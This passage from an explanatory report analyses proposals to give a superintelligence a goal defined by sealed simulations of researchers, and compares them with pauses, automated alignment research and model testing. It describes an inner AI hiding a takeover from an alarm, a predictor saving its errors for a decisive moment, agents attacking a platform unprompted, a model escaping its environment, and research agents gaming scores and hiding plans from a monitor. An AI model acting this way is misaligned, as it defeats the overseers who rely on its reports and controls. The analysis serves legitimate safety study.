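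Sealing the computation doesn't contain this AI. It would only have to take over the virtual world and write the answer itself, and the outer AI would then faithfully carry out the inner AI's wishes. An alarm that stopped the program at the first sign of takeover would have the same weakness as the simulated civilization's radio test, since an AI that knew the rule could hide its takeover.

If the researchers followed carado's advice to put off heavy computation until it was safe, they would lose many of the searches and experiments that made unlimited computing attractive.

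### An answer that does harm

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* illustrates how much a sealed civilization might do with very limited contact with the outside world. Its human characters discover that they live in a simulation run by slower, less intelligent beings. They have ages to study each scrap of information about the outside world, and they take control of that world before the beings there understand what is happening. Yudkowsky meant the story as a warning about AI kept in a box. Researchers simulated inside a sealed computation would be in the same position as his humans.

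The researchers receive no input after the computation starts, but their starting data may include an encyclopedia and detailed memories of the outside world. That is plenty to work out what would persuade people there. A group that had become cruel or fanatical, or an AI that had replaced it, could write an answer that every reader would find convincing.

Shortening the answer offers some protection if people are going to read it. A yes or no lets the sender choose one bit, whereas a one-gigabyte file lets it choose eight billion. A short answer offers much less protection if the outer AI has to run whatever it receives, because Xu estimates that 16 bytes might be enough to specify an inhabited universe.

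Christiano's single number avoids the risk of persuasion because nobody has to read it, but a harmful goal could still determine the number. The designers might add a human veto over the outer AI's plans. That would catch an obviously monstrous answer, but it would also give the AI a person outside the seal to deceive or threaten. They could instead write a few prohibitions into the goal, but the AI could still do anything they forgot to prohibit.

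### People who exist only inside the computation

The dangers discussed so far are to the world outside the computation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *mind crime* for harm that an AI does to minds within its own computations. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagined an AI that creates enormous numbers of conscious simulations to study human psychology, then destroys them when it has learned enough. An outside observer might not be able to distinguish this from ordinary computation.

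Nobody knows whether a simulated person would be conscious. If a detailed enough simulation would be, it is easy to overlook how much human life some of these proposals involve. A QACI chain of 10,000 days with 1,000 copies at each step contains ten million working days, or about 27,000 years of human life. These people would not notice being paused at the end of their day, because their next thought would follow as usual. Deleting them is harder to justify, even if the original person agreed to it. Someone who consents in the morning may change their mind by evening, and most designs give them no way to say so in time.

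A search through simulated worlds, such as the one in Leake's sketch of a goal-program, may have to run a world to discover that it is full of suffering. The people in that world would have suffered even if the search's final choice was excellent.

If an AI only reasons about the computation that defines its goal, and nobody runs it, no one inside the computation suffers. But the AI may simulate people in detail to improve its guesses. When Leake first proposed QACI, she replied to this worry by arguing that an AI with a proper understanding of itself as part of the world would care about its internal computations as much as about anything else. If the plan produced an aligned AI, that AI would therefore avoid simulations that harmed the people in them.

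Leake's reply is reasonable once the AI knows roughly what the user values, and it could guess very early that the user opposes torture. The reply is less convincing for smaller wrongs, such as deleting someone at the end of a day, because the AI might need many detailed simulations to learn what the user thinks about such simulations. The 2023 version of QACI also appears to weaken the reply, because it scores only the AI's final action and does not penalize what the AI simulates while choosing. For the reply to hold, the designers would have to extend the score to the AI's thinking or restrict that thinking separately.

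### What limits would cost

A *bounded search* excludes programs that are too long or take too long to run. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, a participant proposed a version that keeps a useful guarantee. If some efficient program within the limits predicts well, the search's total error will exceed that program's error by no more than the program's length in bits. Another participant objected that a predictor with its own goals could stay within this total and save its errors for the moment that mattered. A time limit would also usually exclude the honest program that simulates our universe, so the search would instead select some shortcut found by brute force, and nobody would know how it worked.

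A gentler method, the *speed prior*, halves a program's weight, a loss of one bit, each time its running time doubles. In the earlier example, a rival universe that had to run a thousand times longer than ours would lose about 10 bits of its 30-bit lead, and one that had to run a billion times longer would lose all of it. Xu adds that fast programs might be malign too, because a fast program can run a search whose results are not selected for speed.

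Another possibility is to choose at random the machine that defines the prior, or to base the choice on precise historical records that would take a lot of computation to simulate. Then the inhabitants of other universes could not tell which version of the prior to target. Xu points out that this fails if they can simulate the history with little computation or coordinate across versions.

The plan for a simulated civilization tries to specify one world completely. This would avoid the prior, but it would require exact physics and an exact starting state. The people in that world could still build a hostile AI or send a harmful answer.

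Admitting only known people keeps out minds that a program search has found or invented, and lets everyone inside consent at the start. This restriction requires brain scans or some other reliable way to identify each person. It also rules out children and new colleagues, so a small group would keep its blind spots for as long as it worked.

The table applies these dangers and limits to the six versions. The entries are judgements, since nobody has built most of these designs.

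| Version | Malign prior | Hostile program search | AI built inside | Harmful answer | People who may suffer | Most useful limit, and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2012 definition | High if the AI or the person relies on the prior | High, because every search is free | High | Becomes the AI's goal unread | Few, unless the AI simulates the process in detail | Bounded search; gives up the unlimited computer |
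| *The Peerless* and the insulated goal-program | High if the people come from a simulated Earth | High in designs that search for worlds | Grows with subjective time | The AI carries it out, or it takes effect inside | Everyone inside, and any test copies | Known people only; needs brain scans |
| QACI | High, because the prior locates the file | High if users request huge calculations | Grows as the notes accumulate | Becomes the AI's goal | Possibly millions of one-day lives | Bounded search; may exclude the honest description |
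| Simulated civilization | Low only if the author can specify the world completely | Low until the settlers have powerful computers | Grows over the generations | The first sender decides | Whole generations | One specified world; needs exact physics |
| Emulated researchers on real computers | Low | Low, because hardware is limited | Similar to a real laboratory, but faster | People can check it or fall for it | Every emulation | Known people only; keeps their blind spots |
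| Language models as stand-ins | Uncertain | Moderate, because training is itself a search | The model may itself be the hostile AI | People can check it or fall for it | Unknown | Less computing; less research |

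## Whether unlimited time in isolation would solve alignment

Even if the designers kept every hostile program out, all the proposals would still depend on able people solving alignment, given enough time, and staying trustworthy while they worked. Nobody has tested this over periods nearly as long as those proposed, so the evidence comes from much shorter and easier tasks.

### Research that extra people cannot speed up

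Nate Soares gave probably the best argument for wanting more years instead of more researchers. In his 2022 toy model, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join. If the AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal because those four projects can't be finished in time, even if all the divisible research gets done.

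Soares was criticizing people who justify work on more powerful AI by the alignment progress it brings. He wasn't recommending simulated researchers, and his numbers are illustrative. But in his model, a sealed computation could help by giving someone enough subjective time to finish the four long projects.

He expected that many people could observe existing AI systems in parallel, but that theoretical work on minds and goals would be mostly sequential. In his view, developing a theory like general relativity requires someone to withdraw for years and rebuild the basic concepts. Research fields also tend to form around subtly mistaken ideas, which a later generation has to replace. If alignment needs three such replacements, even a huge field will probably fail if it has only five years left.

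How much of the work must be done sequentially may depend on how well people can organize it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the means of dividing and recombining research as a separate scarce resource. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that a single project can use more computing power. Better tools of this kind might let people divide some of the work that Soares considers sequential, though probably not the slow rethinking of basic concepts.

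The point about generations is also a problem for some sealed computations. Soares quotes the physicist Max Planck, who thought that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents die and younger people grow up with it. A fixed group of brain emulations, unlike a simulated civilization, might have thousands of years but no younger people.

### Questions that thinking cannot settle

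In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the subject by how people can check the results. Empirical research makes predictions that experiments can test, such as whether a training method reduces cheating. Conceptual research, such as work on the nature of agency or an overall argument that a system is safe, can't be tested when people need to rely on it, so they can only think about it and argue. General relativity took great conceptual insight, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because people could check it with mathematics and observation.

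A sealed group could do as much mathematics and philosophy as it wanted. Carlsmith thinks a safe superintelligence will need conceptual research that nobody can test immediately, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI they can trust to do alignment research mainly through the kinds of experiments they already run. He also notes that some questions about deceptive AI began as theory and became testable once AI systems improved. A group sealed off before then could only have kept studying them in theory.

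One of Carlsmith's critics thought he had underestimated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual thought. The critic had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, and found one figure of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. Repeating both experiments would only have produced the same two figures. The critic proposed that one experiment had instead measured how quickly the chemical clears the gap between two cells. Carlsmith answered that an experiment could probably test this explanation once somebody had proposed it. Isolated researchers with both papers in their library might think of the same explanation, but without experiments they would never learn whether it was right.

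AI researchers are better off than brain scientists in this respect because AI is software. They could build and study AI systems inside the computation, with the dangers already described. But the system they most need to understand is the outer AI, and they are not supposed to run a copy of it, so they would have to choose its goal without ever having observed it.

The starting data could include trained models and the results of earlier tests. The group could also write its answer as conditional instructions for the outer AI to run certain experiments and act on the results. This works well when the group knows which facts it is missing, but it doesn't help with a mistaken assumption that nobody inside has thought to question, which is where an unexpected experimental result would have been most useful.

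### Working in relays

If Soares is right that some ideas take years to form in one person's mind, QACI may never produce them, because only notes connect its 10,000 separate days.

The closest evidence comes from Ought, a non-profit that studied whether people could solve hard problems by splitting them into small, self-contained tasks. Ought (2018) described one of its projects, Relay, as short-term and exploratory. Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* later reported on 103 volunteer programmers who tried it between September and November 2018. The volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that require some programming. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and the code so far, then handed over to someone who had seen none of the previous work.

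The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Some chains went well, including one that reached the right answer in three quick steps. The longest chain, which involved 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that was never fixed.

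One participant remembered opening ten-page documents that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading them sometimes took the whole ten minutes. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a task that required no knowledge of the larger problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

These results don't show how much less a relay achieves than continuous work. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison, most players took only a few turns, and the effort was spread thinly over many problems. Goldhaber said afterwards that he couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software had caused the difficulty.

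QACI gives its user much better conditions than the relay players had. An eight-hour day is 48 times as long as a relay turn, and the notes come from someone with the same habits and vocabulary. But Project Euler players learn at once whether an answer is correct, and the user would have no such check for a theory of human values.

The obvious remedy is better notes, and a commenter suggested that one player in every few should only organize what the others had written. Participants in at least one chain had already recommended something similar. This would probably have saved a lot of reading. But the discussion also mentioned an experiment in which people passed on what they had learned about using a tool. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because that person stopped experimenting too soon. A QACI user whose notes open with a persuasive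 theory might also stop experimenting too soon.

Longer intervals would help more. If a user needs five days to understand the work so far, a one-day interval leaves no time for anything new, while the week that Leake later suggested leaves two days. Even a week would be too short if the subject eventually took years to learn, as advanced mathematics does.

### Dividing the job of checking

Ought soon stopped asking people to produce answers in pieces. Its *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting task needed an enormous tree of smaller ones, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Its new experiments tested whether someone with little information could supervise people who had more.

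In these experiments a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the entire review gave competing answers, one honest and one meant to deceive the judge. Neither expert could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question produced another pair of answers, which went to a different judge with the same limits.

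Ought could not yet show that the honest expert would win reliably. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on one review over more than two months without reaching a final answer. Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies as they competed, but concluded that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on the problem. This is some evidence for Soares's view of research, since even developing a method for working in fragments seemed to require continuous thought.

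Ought (2020) later ran a simpler experiment in which experts made claims about film reviews and supported them with short arguments. Other participants each judged one step of an argument without seeing the rest. The method accepted a claim only if every step seemed sound. People who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With arguments of up to two levels, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time.

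Those figures make the method look better than it was, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data. Two other reasonable rules gave 59% and 55%. Participants disagreed widely about the same step and often failed to notice that evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. The review made clear elsewhere that they were adults, but no short quotation conveyed this.

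Long arguments would be much harder to judge. If judges accept each sound step 98% of the time, a sound four-step argument has a 92% chance of passing, while a sound 200-step argument has about a 2% chance. Several judges could vote on each step, but voting wouldn't correct mistakes that they all make.

People sympathetic to Ought's approach never expected small groups of humans to solve very hard problems this way, and thought success might require much larger trees and a lot of automation. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that the approach is impossible. Ought later turned to forecasting and to Elicit, an AI research assistant, and argued for supervising the steps an AI takes to reach an answer, not just the outcome.

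### What centuries might do to the researchers

A group that works without interruption avoids all these handovers, but its members have to live with each other and the same problem for a very long time. Human minds are fragile. Christiano argues that this makes them easier to specify, but even an accurate copy of a healthy person might not stay healthy for 500 years.

Real experience of isolation covers only a tiny part of such a period. Eight people lived in Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse complex in Arizona, from 1991 to 1993. All of them stayed the full two years, but they split into two factions that hardly spoke. In the Mars-500 experiment, six men completed 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow, though some slept badly and one reported depressive symptoms for most of the mission. These volunteers endured cramped quarters or hunger, which a virtual world could avoid. But they also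 knew when they would go home and could talk to people outside, and the inhabitants of a sealed computation would have neither advantage. The two cases suggest that selected people can remain functional for a year or two, but we cannot infer from them what happens after a century.

A gradual change of values would be harder to recognize as a problem than a mental breakdown, because it might look like progress to everyone who shared it. Someone from 1700 would probably regard many modern moral views as corrupt, and most people today would say that person was wrong. A group's founders might be equally wrong to condemn the values of their later selves, or they might be right. Comparing the later values with the original ones would show that they had changed, but not whether they had improved.

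Bad ideas could also spread without anyone intending harm. A critic of schemes that use many copies of a person imagined a copy that ignores its assigned question and instead reports something it says the person in charge urgently needs to know. If its argument is persuasive enough, other copies will pass it on. If each message has a one in 10,000 chance of producing such an argument, a million messages will produce about a hundred, and the most persuasive will spread furthest whether or not it is true.

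Wei Dai doubted that such schemes would fail in the ways human institutions do. Economists blame many of those failures on people having different interests, and copies of one person would presumably want the same things. The critic answered that start-ups of about 20 people who trusted each other still had trouble coordinating. Another participant described housemates who spent hours each week early in the pandemic negotiating what everyone could do. They were honest with each other and wanted the same result, but they didn't know how much each activity mattered to the others. They finally agreed that anyone who took a risk would pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Shared values would remove some of the incentives to deceive, but people could still make mistakes and persuade each other of nonsense.

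Experiments normally limit this kind of damage. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that supporters of plate tectonics could keep gathering evidence until the doubters had to give in. In philosophy, there may never be such evidence against a bad idea, so its supporters can gain senior positions and appoint people who agree with them. An isolated society that worked mostly on philosophy could go on doing this for a thousand years.

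### Problems that people can already foresee

Stuart Armstrong, who described the siren worlds problem, argued more generally that the conclusions of idealized deliberation cannot be the *definition* of human values. If they were, nobody could coherently say that the deliberation had gone wrong, yet people outside can already name ways in which it might fail, such as harmful social pressure or an environment that twists its inhabitants.

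The reply was that the people inside can foresee the same problems. They can isolate part of their own process, watch it from outside and correct it, so they should be able to prevent any failure we can predict. Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, because any difficulty can be left to wiser versions of ourselves. He wasn't convinced that other people would notice what he had noticed, or that they would notice it before altering themselves. Including many different people would make it more likely that someone would notice, but it would also make the group's social life harder to design.

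Another participant thought that the designers only needed to give the inhabitants a critical set of ideas, from which they could work out the rest. Armstrong largely agreed, and said that a theory of human values would directly supply some of those ideas. He wanted people to deal with the problems of values early and leave the technical ones to their simulated successors, because we understand the pressures on ourselves better than those on simulated people, and share more of the values we hold now than of the values they would hold. This nearly reverses the division of labour in *The Peerless* and QACI, which rely on the people inside to work out what is valuable.

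His objection is strongest against anyone who treats the result as correct by definition. If a designer claims only that the process is more likely to give a good answer than people working outside under time pressure, the objection becomes a reason to prepare the group carefully and to expect some failures that the preparation didn't cover.

Running several groups in parallel offers some protection. If five groups each have an independent 20% chance of going badly wrong, and the outer AI follows the majority, the chance that at least three go wrong is about 6%. Adding a 10% chance that a shared weakness misleads all five raises the total to about 15%, and more groups cannot bring it below 10%.

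The designers could also rotate the members, bringing in fresh copies of the founders to judge the older ones' conclusions. Newcomers would still have the original values, so they might notice that something has gone wrong. But they would first have to understand centuries of work, and the same bad argument that persuaded everyone else might persuade them too. QACI takes rotation to its limit by using a fresh copy every time, so only its notes can drift. *The Peerless* keeps the same minds running, which lets them develop difficult ideas, but they might also deteriorate.

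Deciding when to stop involves a similar conflict. Ending the work after 30 subjective years would limit the strain and the drift, but wouldn't leave time to do two of Soares's 25-year projects one after the other. Waiting until everyone agrees would allow longer projects, but a group may agree because its dissenters have given up. The rule could instead require agreement between groups that have had no contact. That would be better evidence that they are right, though they could still share the same errors.

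### Whether anyone could recognize a good answer

Someone checking research can examine the result or the process that produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a reader of a string theory textbook can check whether its contents are accurate or consider whether the professors who wrote it are competent and honest. Most real judgements combine the two, and people have to rely more on trust in the process when the result is hard to assess.

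In most versions of the sealed computation, the outer AI acts on the answer without waiting for anyone to approve it, so the designers' confidence comes from knowing who went in and under what conditions. Human researchers have an advantage here over an unfamiliar AI because, as Carlsmith observes, people often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work, and less evidence that an AI is. But that evidence comes from ordinary careers, and it becomes less relevant the longer the colleague has lived in an artificial world.

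The results of conceptual research would be especially hard to evaluate. Carlsmith thinks humans have a rather weak record of judging such work, citing persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose judgement would be the standard. More time would not obviously resolve this, since philosophers still disagree after more than two thousand years.

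Layers of overseers could help by dividing a result into pieces, debating it, or training AIs to imitate a slow and careful review. Carlsmith doubts this would help much with very difficult work. He imagines a large team of ordinary online workers evaluating new research in string theory, and thinks they would do badly even with the task divided up and AIs debating the issues. A critic of his essay added that a researcher can usually verify an AI's report that a paper lacks an important idea, but can't verify a report that nothing is missing. Ought's judges had the same trouble on a far smaller scale when they failed to notice that evidence was missing.

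One participant in the discussion of copied people proposed that a group with enough copies might devote 90% or even 99% of its work to oversight and to training its members in clear thinking. The critic replied that designing such oversight seemed about as hard as alignment itself. Carlsmith recommends using experiments to find out which methods of evaluation work, then applying those methods to conceptual questions. An isolated group could test its reviewers, for instance, by planting errors in old arguments and measuring how many they caught, though this would give an error rate only for the kinds of mistake the group already knew how to make.

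## Comparison with conventional alignment plans

Most people who want more alignment work done before somebody builds a dangerous AI propose slowing AI development, having AI systems do the research, or testing and correcting each new model while theorists look for stronger guarantees. The designers of a sealed computation need calendar time as much as the people pursuing these plans do.

### Slowing AI development

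Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about aligning powerful ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he considered the current models a rich source of evidence, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He was convinced because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

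*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026, had already named this goal. Under Amodei's plan, which would pace development without halting it, outside evaluators would work inside each company and check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

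Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal. Donald Trump rejected it, and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had also asked for tighter limits on the advanced chips that China can buy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wanted to keep China from overtaking the United States during a slowdown, but a government that sees itself as the target has less reason to join it.

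Without an agreement, some companies slowed down on their own. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August after one escaped the closed environment where it was running. OpenAI paused training and evaluation again in September. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment. Gangwar (2026) adds in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

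These measures gain little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated their effects with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, which would gain about two months. The gains are small because a company can continue its research with the previous model while it waits.

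Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says that the situation calls for stopping AI development rather than slowing it slightly. He assumes, optimistically, that AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level after it starts improving itself. Even if each 14-day wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, the six waits would add only 84 days.

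Outsiders can't easily confirm that a voluntary pause has happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to continue. However, Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Evaluators inside the companies were supposed to make such promises easier to check, but thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the companies aren't giving them full employee access, partly to hide intellectual property.

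OpenAI would prefer to limit how capable models become. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies keep their models below a shared capability limit until they can monitor them better. One possible measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes two difficulties: companies test on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured after pretraining. Pachocki announced no agreement with other companies. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* had predicted in October that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree.

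Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such a deal, called Plan A, in a scenario where the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies in several countries would continue to develop AI, but under a "verified slowdown" (plan quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026).

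China or the United States might sign the deal and secretly keep developing AI. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win, and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile. A reader disagreed, arguing that China would gain from slowing America even if its own secret project failed. The estimate matters less if a government signs mainly to slow a rival.

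The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favours building an "off switch", its term for the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and later using it for an internationally coordinated halt to the most advanced AI work. Amodei considers a halt infeasible. He also considers it undesirable because he thinks people can build AI safely and would lose great benefits by stopping.

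Soares's toy model includes four 25-year projects that extra people can't speed up. Under this model, a thousand researchers given two extra years would do 2,000 person-years of work without finishing any of the four. Plan A's ten years would not be enough either, unless someone had started the projects long before. A halt could last long enough, but governments would have to maintain it for decades. If no part of alignment takes more than a year or two, however, Amodei's extra time might be plenty.

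### AI systems as alignment researchers

If AI systems could do alignment research, people might get more of it done in the same number of months. Anthropic published work on *automated alignment researchers* in April and August 2026. In the August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find ways to train small language models out of ten faults:

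- agreeing with a user's mistaken belief;
- complying with harmful requests disguised to get past the model's safeguards;
- obeying instructions hidden in data;
- seeking power;
- deceiving people;
- making claims that a source doesn't support;
- treating social groups unequally;
- revealing private information;
- exploiting a flawed measure of success;
- hiding uncertainty.

Four agents first surveyed the literature on one fault. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't adjust the explanation afterwards. After an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents compared results on a shared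 forum.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 made half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if the score on even one benchmark doesn't improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on only the easiest one.

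For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark they had never seen. The gains held on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on them. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

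This comparison is biased towards the agents, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people could choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the graphics processors, so five could work for 48 hours for $960. One researcher's eight-hour day cost $1,200.

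The check for damage to other abilities was fairly coarse. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. They still passed because the tests were too small to distinguish these losses reliably from chance.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases the agent retrained the same model in case it scored higher by chance. In others it copied the format of a benchmark or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a winning method. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring or select only its best results.

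The method also requires a measurable fault, so an agent can't use it to improve a score for one that nobody has discovered. Some serious faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. In 48 hours an agent could complete at most 96 half-hour training runs, but only one two-day experiment. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that automated research will improve capabilities faster than alignment, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

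In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the less structured task of working on unpublished research questions and writing papers about them. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that agents find it harder to decide what is worth finding out than to improve a score. The conceptual work that Carlsmith thinks a safe superintelligence will need is closer to the harder task.

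### Testing each model while theorists look for guarantees

Companies already test each model, correct the problems they find and use the corrected model to help build the next one. Chen and colleagues tried this with alignment on a small scale. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The same kind of audit guided the search and produced the final score, so the result may partly reflect training for the audit.

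If this continues to work, each generation of models could help align the next, and developers would discover many mistakes while models were still too weak to do irreparable harm. For example, Exame reports that OpenAI decided in September not to release the successor to its model Astra, which had done worse than Astra in safety tests.

Nobody knows whether tests on today's models will predict how a superintelligence behaves. Researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute and the research organization Timaeus founded the non-profit Sequent in 2026. Sequent argues that AI companies' experiments are unlikely to justify confidence in a superintelligence before somebody trains one. Its founders want reasons to expect that an AI that behaves well in situations people can control will also behave well in situations they can't. They plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years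 and to raise $100–150 million initially.

One reason to trust a training method would be an *asymptotic guarantee*, a proof that the method brings the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level given enough time and data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Sequent doesn't expect to find one for them. It hopes to prove guarantees under assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. Another approach is to develop a better theory of how neural networks learn, which might rule out certain kinds of failure.

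Sequent's founders say that any of their projects could fail and that none is very likely to succeed alone, so they want to pursue many at once. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed with a probability of 41%. Real projects often share assumptions, which would lower this figure, but one project may also fill a gap left by another. The founders rely heavily on AI systems to speed up the work, though they aren't confident that automation will arrive in time. Researchers can check automated work with proofs, which can expose false progress that an experiment would miss, and can use experiments to find unrealistic assumptions in the proofs.

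Sequent chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because it might have to warn the public if it finds only obstacles. However, its researchers may still need the companies' permission to use the most advanced models, and may need good enough security to get that permission.

### Confidence before launch and correction after it

A defender of a sealed plan can accept Sequent's criticism of testing and extend it. A superintelligence may meet situations that no test resembled, or may have behaved well in tests only because it was too weak to do otherwise. If it goes wrong, people may be unable to correct it. The defender would therefore want simulated researchers to settle its goal before anyone switches it on. Conventional plans also leave much of the choice of goal open. Under Plan A, for example, somebody in 2040 must still decide what a superintelligence should pursue.

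Critics can reply that a sealed plan depends on several new things all working the first time. The definition must pick out the right people, those people must stay sane and reach a good answer, the output channel must deliver it, and the AI must pursue it. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance of success, the plan has a 41% chance. Sequent would have the same chance with five independent projects at 10% each, because it needs only one of them to succeed. The chance of the last step succeeding may be much lower than 80%, since nobody yet knows how to give an AI a formal goal.

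The critics' case is stronger at present because an ordinary developer can still learn from a failed test and change course. This advantage shrinks as AI becomes more capable. Developers who keep building stronger models will eventually train one that could prevent them from correcting it, and they too will then have to rely on what they learned beforehand. Conventional plans let them gather evidence before that point, whereas a sealed plan starts at that point with a goal that, in theory, needs no correction.

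| Plan | Time gained | What must work first | Whether errors show in time | Can people undo it? | Political agreement needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses by single companies | Days to weeks | Nothing new | Only if outsiders can check the pause | Yes | None | The company |
| Plan A | About ten years | Ways to verify compliance | Usually, unless a secret project stays hidden | Yes, but rivals may then race again | The United States and China, at least | Governments |
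| MIRI's halt | As long as governments maintain it | An international off switch | Usually, unless a secret project stays hidden | Yes | Nearly worldwide | Governments |
| AI systems as researchers | Possibly years of work on measurable faults, unknown on others | Agents whose work people can check or trust | Yes, where good tests exist | Yes, until a powerful AI depends on a false result | None | Companies and the researchers who set the tasks |
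| Testing successive models, with more theory | None directly | Tests or proofs that apply to stronger models | Often, while models are weak | Yes, until a model can resist correction | None | Mainly companies |
| A sealed computation as an AI's goal | Unlimited inside, none outside | An exact definition and an AI that pursues it | Only before launch | Probably not | None to launch it | The designers, then the people inside |
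| Emulated researchers on real computers | About five years of work per year on today's hardware | Faithful brain emulations | Sometimes, because people outside can read the research | Yes, until someone acts on a bad answer | Probably a long moratorium first | Whoever controls the machines |

A sealed plan does not depend on politics, which appeals most to people who expect negotiations to fail. A small group could launch the AI without asking the US or Chinese government, but everyone else would have to accept the consequences of a decision that nobody had authorized the group to make.

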